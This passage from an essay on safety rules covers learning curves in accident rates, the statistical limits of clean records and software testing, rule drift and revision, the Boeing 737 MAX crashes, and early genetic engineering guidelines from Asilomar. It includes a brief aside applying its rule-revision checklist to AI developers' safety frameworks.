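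Syringe mix-ups also remain a problem. By 1992, anesthetists at 80 Australian hospitals were reporting incidents to a national program, and about 6 percent of the reports involved the wrong drug. In most of these cases, Cooper writes, the syringe was correctly labeled, as the rule required, but the anesthetist picked it up by mistake.

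## How much experience a safety rule needs

Harvard's anesthesiologists adopted their monitoring standard without proof that it saved lives, and rule-makers often lack such proof. They can learn enough from one accident to write a rule, as they did from the crash of the Model 299, but they need far more experience to know how much safer the rule has made people.

### The experience curve

In many industries, the cost of making something falls by a roughly constant percentage each time total output doubles. Haunschild and Sullivan (2002), in *Learning from Complexity*, saw a similar pattern in airline accidents. In its simplest form, the relationship is:

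accident rate after N exposures = first rate × N^(−b)

The number b sets how steeply the rate falls with experience. On an "80 percent curve", each doubling of experience cuts the rate to 80 percent of its previous value, so 2^(−b) = 0.8 and b is about 0.32. After ten doublings, the rate is 0.8^10, or about a ninth, of its initial value.

But ten doublings require about a thousand times as much experience. An industry that has made 1,000 flights would reach a ninth of its current accident rate at about a million flights, and would need about a billion to cut it by the same factor again. If the number of flights per year stays constant, each doubling takes as long as the industry's history up to that point.

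Some accidents may have causes that practice does not remove. If so, the accident rate levels off at a floor, and the formula becomes floor + (first rate − floor) × N^(−b). The table compares two imaginary industries on an 80 percent curve, both starting at 100 accidents per million exposures.

| Doublings of experience | Accidents per million, no floor | Accidents per million, floor of 10 |
|---|---|---|
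| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 51 | 56 |
| 10 | 11 | 20 |
| 20 | 1.2 | 11 |

These two industries are hard to tell apart after three doublings, because a difference of a few accidents could be chance. After twenty doublings, one is almost ten times as dangerous as the other. So an industry's early progress is a poor guide to whether it will ever reach one accident in a million.

Real accident rates have fallen roughly as expected. In figures reproduced by Haunschild and Sullivan, Alaska Airlines' rate dropped from 95.5 accidents per million departures in the late 1950s to 3.3 in the early 1980s, and American's dropped from 24.8 to 3.8. But an airline's total flights rise every year, so any other improvement over the same period, such as the change from piston engines to jets, will look like an effect of experience.

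When bad operators leave an industry, the result can also look like learning. Suppose ten airlines have 2 accidents per million flights, another ten have 8, and all fly equally often. The average is 5. If five of the worse airlines go bankrupt, the average falls to 4. An 80 percent learning curve predicts the same drop when experience doubles, but here no airline has learned anything. Passengers are safer either way, but this improvement stops once the bad airlines have gone.

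### What organizations learn from accidents

To separate learning from these other changes, researchers compare organizations with different histories. Haunschild and Sullivan studied 1,346 accidents and less serious incidents at 310 US airlines between 1983 and 1997. They sorted the causes into 23 types and calculated how varied each airline's causes had been over the previous three years, giving recent events more weight. Their index is −Σ p ln p, where p is the share of causes of each type. An accident with four different types of cause scores 1.39, while one with four causes of the same type scores zero.

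They then used a regression to predict each airline's later rate of accidents and incidents, controlling for its size, age, profits and number of past events, and for the experience of the whole industry. The average rate was 4.07 events per 100,000 departures. An increase of one standard deviation in the variety of causes within an airline's individual events predicted about 0.88 fewer later events per 100,000 departures. The same increase in variety across all of its events predicted about 1.66 fewer. The number of past events had a much smaller effect, about 0.2 for one standard deviation. However, airlines with many events also tended to have varied ones, so the two effects are hard to separate.

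One airline executive gave Haunschild and Sullivan an example of how variety in accidents might help. Within a year, a pilot at the airline crashed after deciding not to de-ice the plane, and a maintenance crew forgot to replace covers on two engines, which then lost their oil in flight. Because the accidents looked so different, the airline searched for something they had in common instead of blaming the pilot for one and the mechanics for the other. It found that its staff were rushing to keep departures on time.

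Airlines generally did not learn to avoid a kind of accident by having it repeatedly, except when the accidents had a single cause. The largest airlines did not seem to benefit from having different kinds of accidents either. Their accident rates fell as the whole industry gained experience, perhaps because they learned from other airlines, or because they got better equipment or stricter regulators.

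Freight railroads also learn from one another. In *Aspiration Performance and Railroads’ Patterns of Learning from Train Wrecks and Crashes*, Baum and Dahlin (2007) analyzed the accident costs of the largest US freight railroads from 1975 to 2001. They found that when a railroad's accident rate moved away from the level it was aiming for, the railroad benefited less from its own experience and more from that of others. In a later chapter, *My Accident or Yours?*, Dahlin and Baum point out that outside agencies also help, by recommending changes after particular accidents and by regulating in response to patterns across the industry. A small railroad might never have enough accidents to notice a pattern that is obvious in national figures.

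Space launches fail often enough for researchers to compare the effects of failure and success. NASA counted 142 failures in 2,309 orbital launches from 1989 to 2017, about 1 in 16. In *Failing to Learn?*, Madsen and Desai (2010) concluded that organizations learn more from failures than from successes and forget the lessons more slowly. According to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*, they analyzed more than 4,600 launches in nine countries between 1957 and 2004, 426 of which failed, and estimated how past results changed the odds of another failure. After a year, organizations kept 89 percent of what they had learned from failures, but only 34 percent of what they had learned from successes.

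If knowledge kept fading at those rates for five years, an organization would retain more than half of what it learned from a failure but less than 1 percent of what it learned from a success. These percentages come from the weight the statistical model gave to old launches, not from tests of what engineers remembered.

In 2002 a piece of insulation broke off during a launch of NASA's space shuttle Atlantis and damaged a booster. The mission succeeded, and there was little follow-up, according to University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010). A few months later insulation broke off during Columbia's launch. The crew of seven died, and the investigation produced 29 recommendations. After losing Challenger in 1986, NASA had added safety staff and strengthened its procedures, but UT News' *On Challenger Anniversary,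 We Need to Remember Lessons* (2016) describes how those lessons faded as deadlines became more important.

Some of the statistics in this field may be unreliable. In *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, Bennett and Snyder (2017) simulated 1,000 attempts at a task, each with the same 1 percent chance of failure, so the simulation contained no learning. They then ran the usual regression, which predicts failure from running totals of past successes and past failures. The regression appeared to show that failures made later success more likely.

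The mistake arises because successes accumulate between one failure and the next, while the total number of failures stays the same. Each of these stretches ends with a failure, just when its success total is highest, so successes seem to cause failure. The regression then has to offset this with an estimate that past failures make people safer.

Bennett and Snyder also ran the usual regression on records of US liver transplants. Hospitals appeared to learn from patients' deaths, but the apparent effect was only about half as large as the false effect the regression produces in random data. They also checked directly whether a death within a day of surgery made the hospital's next patient safer. The next patient was, if anything, more likely to die, perhaps because the hospital had not yet fixed whatever was wrong.

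They list the airline, railroad and launch studies among those that use similar methods, but do not claim to have refuted them. The criticism seems most serious for Madsen and Desai, who used running totals of both successes and failures. Haunschild and Sullivan's main result is probably less vulnerable, because it concerns the variety of causes and they looked back only three years.

### The rule of three

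These studies all had accidents to analyze. Rule-makers often have a record without any, and need to know how reassuring it is.

Suppose that every trial has the same chance p of an accident, and that no trial affects another. The chance of getting through n trials without an accident is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest risk that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5 percent:

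(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three. If the true risk were higher than 3/n, a record this clean would happen less than one time in twenty. The true risk could also be much lower, even zero.

After 20,000 uneventful trials, the upper limit on the risk is 3 in 20,000, or about 1 in 6,700. Even if the fertilizer had never changed, BASF's 20,000 safe blasts at Oppau would have been compatible with an average of one disaster every 6,700 blasts, which is a terrible risk for a factory that blasts routinely.

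Showing that a risk is below one in a million takes 3 million trials without an accident. A hospital that gives 10,000 anesthetics a year would need 300 years to run that many. One accident during that time, even if it was bad luck, would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million trials.

The rule also works only if future trials resemble past ones. Only about 13 of the blasts at Oppau were in the drier fertilizer, and the exact formula gives an upper limit of about one in five for 13 trials. Similarly, 3,000 uneventful operations on healthy adults give an upper limit of 1 in 1,000 for healthy adults, but none for newborns.

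One trial can also change the risk of the next. In 1988 an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 lost a large part of its cabin roof in flight. *Anatomy of a Disaster* (Downer, 2010) uses the case to argue that some accidents are unavoidable. The plane had made nearly 90,000 flights. By the rule of three, that record would put the risk of the next flight below about 1 in 30,000. But each flight had added to the metal fatigue, so the long record was partly a reason to worry.

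### Why testing cannot show extreme reliability

Software failures are even harder to rule out by testing than metal failures, although software does not wear out. Airliner designers often work to a limit of one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that even this limit leaves about a one in ten chance of such a failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. They argue that testing cannot show that complex software meets the limit.

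If an observer starts with no opinion about how often a program fails and then watches it run for T hours without failing, the chance that it will run for at least another t hours without failing is T/(T + t). When t equals T, the chance is one half, so a program that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has only an even chance of running for another 1,000 without one. For an even chance of a billion more hours without a failure, the observer must first see a billion hours without one, which would take about 114,000 years. Testing 1,000 copies at once would reduce this to about 114 years, which is still too long for a manufacturer to wait.

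Finding and fixing faults makes a program more reliable, but with diminishing returns. In one military-style command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, the estimated average time between failures rose from 289 to 1,054 units as total testing time rose from 6,380 to 74,364. Testing time grew almost twelvefold while the time between failures grew less than fourfold, so the failure rate fell by about 30 percent with each doubling of testing. That is faster than the 20 percent fall on an 80 percent curve.

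Testing has diminishing returns because testers tend to find the most troublesome faults first. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and in some large systems engineers eventually reach a floor of the kind described earlier, where a repair is as likely to make the program worse as better.

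A manufacturer might point to its record with earlier products. If an observer starts with no opinion about a development method and sees it succeed n times out of n, the expected chance that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes this is 11/12, so the next product still has a one-in-twelve chance of falling short. Even this estimate depends on the next product being like the others, and engineers have no agreed way to measure how similar two programs are.

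Strong prior knowledge can justify more confidence, but Littlewood and Strigini show that nearly all of the confidence must then come from that knowledge rather than from testing. Someone who wants even odds of a million hours without failure, after testing for only a thousand, must more or less believe the million-hour figure before the test begins.

One sensible response is to depend less on any single program. Under British nuclear guidelines at the time, engineers were never to assume that safety software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. By the rule of three, 30,000 realistic tests without a failure could support that figure. A plant that needed more protection had to add a separate safety system.

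Littlewood and Strigini (2011) wrote in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that their basic argument still held, but they objected to readers who had taken it to set a fixed numerical limit. How much anyone can show about a system's dependability varies with the system and the available evidence. A shutdown program with a few lines of code is much easier to assess than an air traffic control network.

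### Evidence that can replace accident counts

Near misses are the most direct substitute because there are more of them. Between 1986 and 1996, the nine largest US airlines had about six serious incidents for every accident, according to Haunschild and Sullivan. But a near miss helps only if people recognize it as one, and the launch study found that organizations learned little from small failures. Some causes of rare disasters may also produce no near misses. As airlines get safer, even serious incidents become scarce, so the Flight Safety Foundation (2022) argues that airlines should also learn from ordinary flights. These can show how crews routinely adapt to problems, but it is harder to tell which adaptations matter for safety.

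Engineers can also test parts separately. Suppose a disaster happens only if two safety devices fail together, and each fails once in 1,000 demands. If they fail independently, both will fail together once in a million demands. Engineers can support the figure for each device with about 3,000 tests without a failure, whereas testing the whole system would take 3 million. But if a shared fault, such as a power cut, disables both devices once in 100,000 demands, the true risk is about eleven times as high, and testing the devices separately would not reveal it. Having different teams write backup software reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. Littlewood and Strigini report that separately written programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs.

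Physical theory can make a single test much more informative. A boiler that survives well above its working pressure will very probably survive at its working pressure, because stress rises smoothly with pressure. Software has no equivalent, since a program can handle a million inputs correctly and fail on one that looks almost the same. Mathematical proof can cover every input, but it applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may leave something out. Physical theories can also leave something out, as the Oppau explosion showed.

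Airlines use simulation to let people practice for accidents that have never happened, although there are far too many possible combinations of failures to simulate them all. Computers have also become cheap enough to run enormous numbers of software tests. Littlewood and Strigini point out that this moves much of the doubt to the simulator and to the method for judging whether each result is correct. A billion simulated flights provide no evidence about ice on the wings if the simulator leaves out ice. Engineers can compare a simulator with real flights, but they have few real cases of the rare conditions that worry them most.

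## How written rules go out of date and known hazards become new again

Even a rule based on long experience can fail when conditions change. BASF's blasting rule at Oppau seemed to work for years, until the company changed how it dried its fertilizer. After people have proposed, tested, taught and used a safety rule, somebody should check whether it still works, and change or withdraw it if it doesn't. Organizations can neglect these later steps for a long time without noticing any harm.

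### Two views of rules

Hale and Borys reviewed research since 1986 on workplace safety rules and found two conflicting views of what a rule is. In the top-down view, experts decide in advance on the best way to do a job, their rules limit what workers may do, and managers should suppress violations. In the bottom-up view, skilled workers are the experts. They adapt written rules to situations that the rule writers could not foresee, and much of their skill is in doing this well.

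Top-down rules are easy for beginners to follow and for inspectors to check, but they tend to stay the same until an accident forces a change. Workers' own adaptations keep up with changes in the job, but they often stay unwritten, so nobody else can check them for new dangers or tell whether a departure from the rules is skilled or careless.

Hale and Borys tried to combine the two in a cycle of rule management, which Hale and colleagues set out in nine steps. The cycle starts with supervisors monitoring how people use the existing rules and evaluating whether the rules work and why people break them. Supervisors enforce the good rules, help people deal with exceptions, and redesign or scrap the bad rules. If an activity may need a new rule, the organization first analyzes how people do the work and which dangers need a rule. It then writes the rule with the people who will use it, tests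 and approves it, trains them to use and adapt it, and goes back to monitoring.

Monitoring compliance is only part of making sure a procedure works. If a hospital replaced its anesthesia machine but kept the old machine's flushing time, a compliance audit would find nothing wrong. The hospital would discover the problem only by checking whether the flushing still works.

Hale and colleagues argue that rules from an outside regulator weaken the cycle, because a company can monitor such a rule but cannot redesign or scrap it. Managers then start by asking which rules apply to them rather than which rules work. This seems plausible, but it is mostly an inference from the framework. The Mercatus Center at George Mason University commissioned the paper to discuss how to reduce the burden of regulation, and Hale and Borys offered their cycle for others to test in the field.

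### Work as written and work as done

In *Goal Conflicts, Classical Management and Constructivism*, Boskeljon-Horst, De Boer and colleagues (2022) studied how a Dutch air force squadron with 55 staff and about 30 aircraft dealt with its rules. The researchers asked 12 of the staff what made their jobs difficult and how they coped, and collected 33 situations in which the squadron's goals conflicted. In almost all of them, following the rules got in the way of productivity, safety or building expertise.

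Staff had developed informal routines for 22 of the 33 situations. Some were harmless. For example, applying to use land for an exercise took at least two weeks of paperwork, so someone condensed the necessary information onto one page. But 12 broke a rule or guideline, and the squadron hid seven of those from the rest of the air force.

The researchers judged that 19 of the routines improved productivity, four made the work safer and four made it slightly riskier. Staff had tested only one routine for new risks and shared only one with other units, and the air force had written none of the routines into its rules. As a result, other squadrons could not copy the good routines and safety staff could not stop the risky ones.

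The study provides little evidence of how often rules obstruct work, because Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues chose a squadron that seemed good at improvising, asked about difficulties, and discarded situations without a conflict. They also relied on interviews and their own ratings, so they cannot show whether the routines led to more or fewer accidents.

### Drift under pressure for output

Informal routines can become more dangerous over time without anyone deciding that they should. Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, imagined people working within three boundaries, beyond which the company fails financially, the workload becomes unacceptable, or the work is no longer safe. Managers press for efficiency, and workers try to save effort. People constantly try small variations in how they work, and these pressures favor the cheaper and easier ones, so the work tends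 to move toward the safety boundary.

Rasmussen called this "migration", meaning that behavior drifts toward danger. He was not describing hazards that become routine.

Having several safeguards can hide the drift. If someone skips one check and the others still hold, nothing happens, so skipping it appears safe. Whether it is safe depends on what people in other departments have stopped doing. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge, in Belgium, with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. Rasmussen traced the accident to decisions in separate parts of the business. Managers had transferred the ship to that route and pressed for quick departures, the berth did not suit the ship, and trucks and passengers often exceeded the planned load. Each department was trying to do its job efficiently, and few people could see how the decisions combined.

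He thought safety campaigns could resist the drift, but only while they continued. Wider safety margins might not help much, because people tend to use them up. He preferred to show people where the boundary was and let them practice coping near it.

The evidence for drift comes largely from accident investigations, and an investigator who works backward from a disaster will probably find some neglected safeguards. Nobody seems to have counted how many organizations drift in the same way without an accident, or correct themselves in time. *Modeling Rasmussen’s Dynamic Modeling Problem* reproduced the drift in a computer simulation, which supports the logic of Rasmussen’s account but cannot show how common drift is.

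### Rules that pile up

Organizations often respond to an accident by adding a rule. Hale, Heijer and Koornneef (2003) note that this happens even after deaths in pastimes such as hill walking and canoeing. If nobody broke a rule, investigators tend to see a gap in the rules, and a regulator fills it with a specific instruction. Hale and colleagues add that people are more likely to blame a regulator for missing a new problem than for controlling an old one too strictly. Industry groups also lobby for rules that help them, and other groups then lobby for exceptions.

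Removing a rule is harder to justify than adding one. Dekker (2014), in *Employees*, quotes René Amalberti as explaining that aviation rules keep accumulating because nobody knows which ones keep flights safe, so nobody can be sure that an old one is safe to remove. This is partly because accidents are so rare that regulators would have to wait years to see whether removing a rule had done any harm.

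A large collection of rules can become dangerous. In 2008, two years before the Deepwater Horizon explosion, BP warned that it had "too many risk processes" and that they had become too complicated to manage effectively. Dekker also describes an Australian wildlife surveyor who had to wear a hard hat in treeless fields, as well as long sleeves, long trousers and steel-capped boots. This clothing could make heatstroke more likely. Small businesses may never find the rules that apply to them. According to Hale and colleagues, managers of these businesses tend to assume that the rules match common sense and wait for an inspector to correct them.

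These examples do not show that fewer rules would generally be safer. Dekker accepts that regulation and standardization made work much safer in the twentieth century, but argues that adding more now brings smaller gains. He cites a survey in which construction experts rated safety plans, policies and recordkeeping among the least worthwhile measures. But that survey collected opinions and did not compare accident rates.

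The Netherlands has tried having employers, unions and professional bodies compile catalogues of good practice for their own industries. Once inspectors approve a catalogue, the government can repeal most of its own detailed regulations. As Hale and colleagues point out, this may not reduce the number of rules. It might still make them easier to keep up to date, because the people who write them are closer to the work.

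### When the system changes

People can follow a sensible rule exactly and still cause harm if the system around it has changed. Leveson's *Safety-III* describes a hospital that introduced a new kind of surgery for which patients needed a particular medication beforehand. The nurse had never given it before similar operations, where leaving it out had caused no harm, and nobody told her that the new operation was different. The standard conversation between doctor and nurse before surgery did not cover the drug because it had never needed to. Each person thought someone else was responsible for giving it.

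The hospital had the same problem three times before investigators examined the whole system. Retraining the nurse would have done little to help the next nurse. The hospital needed to change the conversation, its records and the way it introduced new operations.

Regulators may take much longer than hospitals to notice such changes. Rasmussen cites an estimate that US agencies typically needed six to ten years to develop detailed rules. He thought detailed instructions from above could work in stable conditions, but that fast-changing technology called for general duties, which companies could translate into specific rules themselves. This makes the rules easier to update, but it depends on each company knowing how its own changes affect safety.

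### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 first flew in 1967, and airlines began to fly the MAX version in 2017. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, so Boeing mounted them higher and farther forward. When the nose was high relative to the oncoming air, the engine housings produced extra lift, which made it too easy for the pilot to raise the nose further. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counteract this. MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail.

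Boeing first intended MCAS only for unusual maneuvers at high speed. It activated only when the nose angle and g-force were both high, and it could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. During development, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, where the stabilizer has less effect. Boeing also raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and dropped the g-force condition. One faulty angle sensor could then activate MCAS repeatedly.

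Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. It reasoned that if MCAS malfunctioned, pilots would recognize the problem as a runaway stabilizer, a known hazard for which they had memorized a procedure. They were to hold the control column firmly and disconnect the autopilot. If the stabilizer kept moving, they were to flip two switches to cut off its electric motor, then adjust it with a hand wheel. Boeing's safety assessment assumed pilots would respond correctly within about four seconds.

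The MCAS fault was hard to recognize as a runaway stabilizer. Pilots expected a runaway stabilizer to move continuously, but MCAS moved it for up to about ten seconds at a time. MCAS stopped if the pilot pressed the switches that adjust the stabilizer, and could start again five seconds after the pilot released them. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the control column stopped the motor from pushing the nose down, but this did not stop MCAS. The faulty sensor also triggered a stall warning that shook the column and made the two pilots' airspeed and altitude readings disagree, so the pilots had several other possible problems to consider.

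The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing had tested how pilots responded to the stabilizer's movement without simulating these other warnings. A congressional investigation later found that a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation in a 2012 simulator session, and judged the result catastrophic. So Boeing had some evidence before any airline flew the plane that it was wrong to assume pilots would respond within four seconds.

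On October 28, 2018, a Lion Air crew in Indonesia encountered the fault with an extra pilot riding in the cockpit. The crew cut off the stabilizer motor and flew on to Jakarta, but their report did not mention the control column shaking or the procedure they had used. The next morning, the same plane took off with a different crew. The captain countered MCAS more than 20 times, but neither pilot cut off the motor, and the plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard.

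About a week later, Boeing and the FAA reminded pilots to use the runaway stabilizer procedure. Boeing also began to change the software. In December, the FAA estimated that MCAS could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody corrected it, but let the planes keep flying. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after takeoff, killing 157 people and bringing the total to 346. Its pilots had cut off the motor. But the plane was flying very fast, with its engines still near takeoff power, and the force of the air made the hand wheel extremely hard to turn. The pilots apparently switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

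The procedure could work, as the first Lion Air crew showed, and mistakes by maintenance staff and pilots contributed to the crashes. But a procedure that works only if the crew is lucky or unusually quick does not reliably control a hazard. By the definitions used earlier, Boeing had made a proceduralizable hazard novel again for the people who had to deal with it.

Regulators grounded the MAX worldwide, and the FAA did not clear it to fly again until November 2020. The revised software compares two sensors and shuts off if they disagree. It activates only once each time the nose rises too far, and pilots can always overcome it with the control column. The FAA also revised the procedures and required simulator training.

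In December 2020, Congress passed a law that changed certification more broadly. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about systems that can alter an airplane's flight path without a pilot's command. The FAA must approve the company employees who do certification work on its behalf. Congress also ordered an expert review of the assumptions about how quickly pilots respond. These changes directly address the untested assumption, but the FAA still has to notice when a modest change to an old design makes an old procedure unsuitable.

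### Skilled people and system design

After accidents like these, some researchers want organizations to rely more on the people who do the work. Dekker argues that when workers depart from a rule, managers should consider whether the workers are making up for a flawed design. He quotes Hale and Borys, who observed that in some disasters the people who broke the rules survived and those who obeyed died. Their examples are the Mann Gulch wildfire of 1949 and the 1988 fire on Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform. These cases show that obeying a rule can be fatal, but not that breaking rules is usually safer in an emergency, because nobody has made a similar list of people who died after ignoring good instructions.

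Erik Hollnagel, another safety researcher, recommends a related approach he calls Safety-II, which studies how people make things go right as well as why accidents happen. Leveson, an engineer at MIT, thinks this is a poor way to learn about rare dangers. Someone who skips a step a hundred times without incident may conclude that it is unnecessary, when the conditions in which it matters have not occurred yet. Hospitals used the Therac-25 radiation machine hundreds of times before a design flaw, combined with changes in how operators used it, caused a patient to receive a massive overdose.

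Leveson agrees that people must be able to depart from procedures, but says designers have to make this possible. Drawing on Rasmussen, she says people need to know that something is going wrong, have accurate information about the system in time to act, and have some way to intervene. She also defends procedures for emergencies, since a pilot with twenty seconds left cannot reason from first principles.

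The MAX fell short of all three requirements to some degree. Pilots had not heard of MCAS before the first crash, the warnings pointed to several different problems, and the hand wheel was barely usable in the second crash. More skill or freedom to adapt would have helped the pilots only to a limited extent.

Leveson credits the systems approach with much of aviation's safety record, and says that some organizations that followed a rival school of thought had terrible accidents. Neither claim rests on a controlled comparison. Her requirements are still useful because designers can check them before anyone is hurt. Asking experienced staff what they actually do can then reveal where the designers were wrong. The UK's workplace safety regulator, HSE, takes a similar middle position on the notes and diagrams that operators make for themselves, telling employers not to ignore or ban them as long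 as they describe safe ways of working.

### Signs of good and bad revision

Rules have to change, but people can use that as an excuse to drop a rule that has become inconvenient. Nobody seems to have tested which kinds of revision lead to fewer accidents, but the cases so far suggest some questions to ask.

| Question | Suggests learning | Suggests convenience |
|---|---|---|
| Why change the rule now? | New evidence about the hazard or about how the rule works | A deadline or cost, or someone is about to reach the limit |
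| Who examined the evidence? | People who use the rule, and someone who does not gain from the change | Mainly the people who gain |
| Did anyone look for new risks? | Yes, in a limited trial or a realistic simulation | No, or only under easy conditions |
| What replaces the old protection? | Another safeguard, or evidence that nobody needs it | Nothing, or a general promise to be careful |
| What would reverse the change? | A measurement and a limit chosen in advance | Nobody has said |

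A commercial motive alone does not make a revision bad. Boeing pressed for the ETOPS rules because it wanted to sell more twin-engine planes, but the FAA based its decision to relax the old limit on engine shutdown counts and could withdraw its approval if the counts rose.

Regulators outside safety use similar methods. The FCA, the UK's financial services regulator, chooses outcomes and measurements for a new rule, monitors them, and considers changing or revoking the rule if the evidence suggests it is not working. Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues recommend testing a change in working practice in a controlled trial first. They also suggest that people who knowingly depart from a rule should explain why and afterward discuss the results and risks with colleagues.

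A fall in reported incidents is weak evidence for relaxing a rule, because people may have stopped reporting them. Leveson cites research on schemes that rewarded groups for having the fewest accidents and incidents. Under these schemes, reports fell but serious accidents increased. Dekker describes a study of Finnish construction and manufacturing from 1977 to 1991 in which lower rates of reported incidents were associated with higher death rates (a correlation of −0.82). Such a correlation cannot show that underreporting caused the deaths, but it is a good reason to check a low incident count against other evidence.

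The questions in the table also apply to AI developers that revise their safety frameworks, and the answers will sometimes conflict. The 2020 law that followed the MAX crashes barred the FAA from certifying new airliner models after December 27, 2022, unless they had a modern system for ranking cockpit warnings by urgency. Two versions of the MAX were still awaiting certification at the deadline, and Congress exempted them that month. Boeing had argued that different warning systems might confuse pilots who moved between MAX versions. In return, Congress required other improvements across the MAX fleet, including an additional source of nose-angle data and a way to silence false stall warnings. These changes replaced some of the lost protection, and Boeing's argument was reasonable. But Boeing could have made it in 2020, and the approaching deadline probably explains the timing better than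 any new evidence about the warnings.

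## Rules written before the accidents in genetic engineering and nuclear power

Boeing had decades of flying to draw on when it relied on an old procedure to cover a new fault. The people who wrote the first safety rules for genetic engineering and civilian nuclear power had almost no accidents to learn from, and nobody wanted to wait for a disaster before writing them. Writing a rule at that stage risks premature codification, which can do harm in three ways. The rule may address the wrong cause. People may build equipment, training and careers around it before anyone can correct it, which makes it hard to change. Or it may draw attention away from hazards it leaves out, as the Hyderabad Commissions did when they encouraged anesthetists to disregard the pulse.

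Waiting to write rules also has drawbacks. In 1980 David Collingridge, a British historian of science, described what people now call Collingridge's dilemma. While a technology is new, society can easily control it but does not know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, companies and customers depend on the technology and resist changing it. He wrote, "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?*, 2012). His remedy was to prefer decisions that people can easily reverse if they prove wrong.

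*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, argues that the dilemma is real but less serious than it sounds. New technologies often do harm in familiar ways. A new engine, for example, may emit a pollutant that regulators already understand. Control can also stay strong for a long time, especially over scientific research, which depends on public money and involves fairly few people.

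### The moratorium and the Asilomar rules

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by cutting DNA from one organism and joining it to DNA from another, and to grow the result in bacteria. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, joined bacterial DNA to DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that can cause tumors in hamsters. His work worried other biologists at a meeting in June 1971, according to *Promoting biotechnology applications in China through effective biosafety education and communication*. The usual laboratory bacterium, *E. coli*, has relatives in every human gut, so an escaped strain might carry tumor genes from person to person. Biochemists did much of this work, and *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* notes that they had less experience with biological risks than microbiologists did.

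In 1974 Berg and several colleagues asked scientists to postpone the experiments that worried them most until an international conference could assess the risks. About 140 people, mostly biologists but also lawyers, physicians and journalists, met at Asilomar, California, from February 24 to 27, 1975. They agreed that scientists should build containment into the design of each experiment and match its strength to the estimated risk. *Exploring the Impact of Tensions in Stakeholder Norms* reports that the participants expected the risk estimates to be intuitive at first and wanted containment levels reassessed as knowledge improved.

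The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of US biomedical research, turned these principles into guidelines in 1976. They set four levels of physical containment, from P1, ordinary careful laboratory practice, to P4, a sealed laboratory like those used for the deadliest germs. For some experiments, scientists also had to use weakened bacteria, such as a strain that needed nutrients the human gut lacks. The guidelines banned a few kinds of experiment, including deliberately releasing the organisms, and required each institution to set up a biosafety committee. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* describes a similar four-level scheme that US agencies had established for germs in general by 1979. Some AI developers have since borrowed the idea of graded levels.

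Since nobody could measure the risk of a given experiment, the guidelines used the source of the DNA as a stand-in. DNA from primates needed stricter containment than DNA from most other animals, because a virus hidden in it seemed more likely to infect people. This measure was rough, and scientists with the same evidence could reasonably prefer different rules. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* describes how one European advisory body compared the American guidelines with a British set in 1976 and left each country to choose, while another recommended the British version.

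The rules soon affected commercial research. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, two groups trying to clone the human insulin gene needed a strict-containment (P4) laboratory. Herbert Boyer, a founder of the biotechnology company Genentech, did not want to work in one, so in February 1977 he arranged for chemists to build an insulin gene from scratch. The NIH guidelines were meant for natural DNA that might contain unknown animal or viral genes, so they did not cover a synthetic gene. It contained only what the chemists had put there, and the main reason for strict containment did not apply.

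### Testing the feared hazard

Biologists could test some of their fears directly. In Britain, volunteers swallowed K-12, the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, and it disappeared from their bodies within days. In 1977 specialists in intestinal infections met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and concluded that inserting foreign DNA into K-12 would not turn it into an epidemic germ.

Malcolm Martin, Wallace Rowe and their colleagues at the NIH tested the tumor-virus scenario with polyoma, a virus that infects mice very easily. They put a complete copy of its genes into *E. coli* and gave the live bacteria to mice by mouth and by injection. None of the mice that received bacteria with a single copy of the viral genes became infected. This was much better evidence than a few years without an accident, because the team had tried to cause the feared infection in an animal that would readily show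 it.

The NIH relaxed the guidelines in steps, and most of the strict rules lasted less than four years. At the end of 1978 it exempted several classes of experiment, and in January 1980 it moved most work with K-12 to the lowest containment level. It also gave local committees more decisions and cut duplicate reviews, according to *Policy and Governance Perspectives for Regulation of Genome Edited Crops*.

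### Whether the DNA rules were needed

James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, signed the 1974 call for a moratorium but later decided it was a mistake. Critics like him had a good case. The feared epidemics never came, and the tests suggested that most of the experiments would have been safe in an ordinary laboratory. Gut bacteria had also been exposed to stray DNA from dead cells throughout animal evolution. The rules delayed useful research, though nobody seems to have worked out by how much.

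Defenders can reply that nobody had those test results in 1975, and that scientists ran several of the tests because of the worry. Rules that were too strict would delay some experiments, but if the fear was correct and there were no rules, scientists might have released something nobody could recall. This is a good argument for temporary strictness, but it would justify almost any restriction if nobody had to look for evidence afterward.

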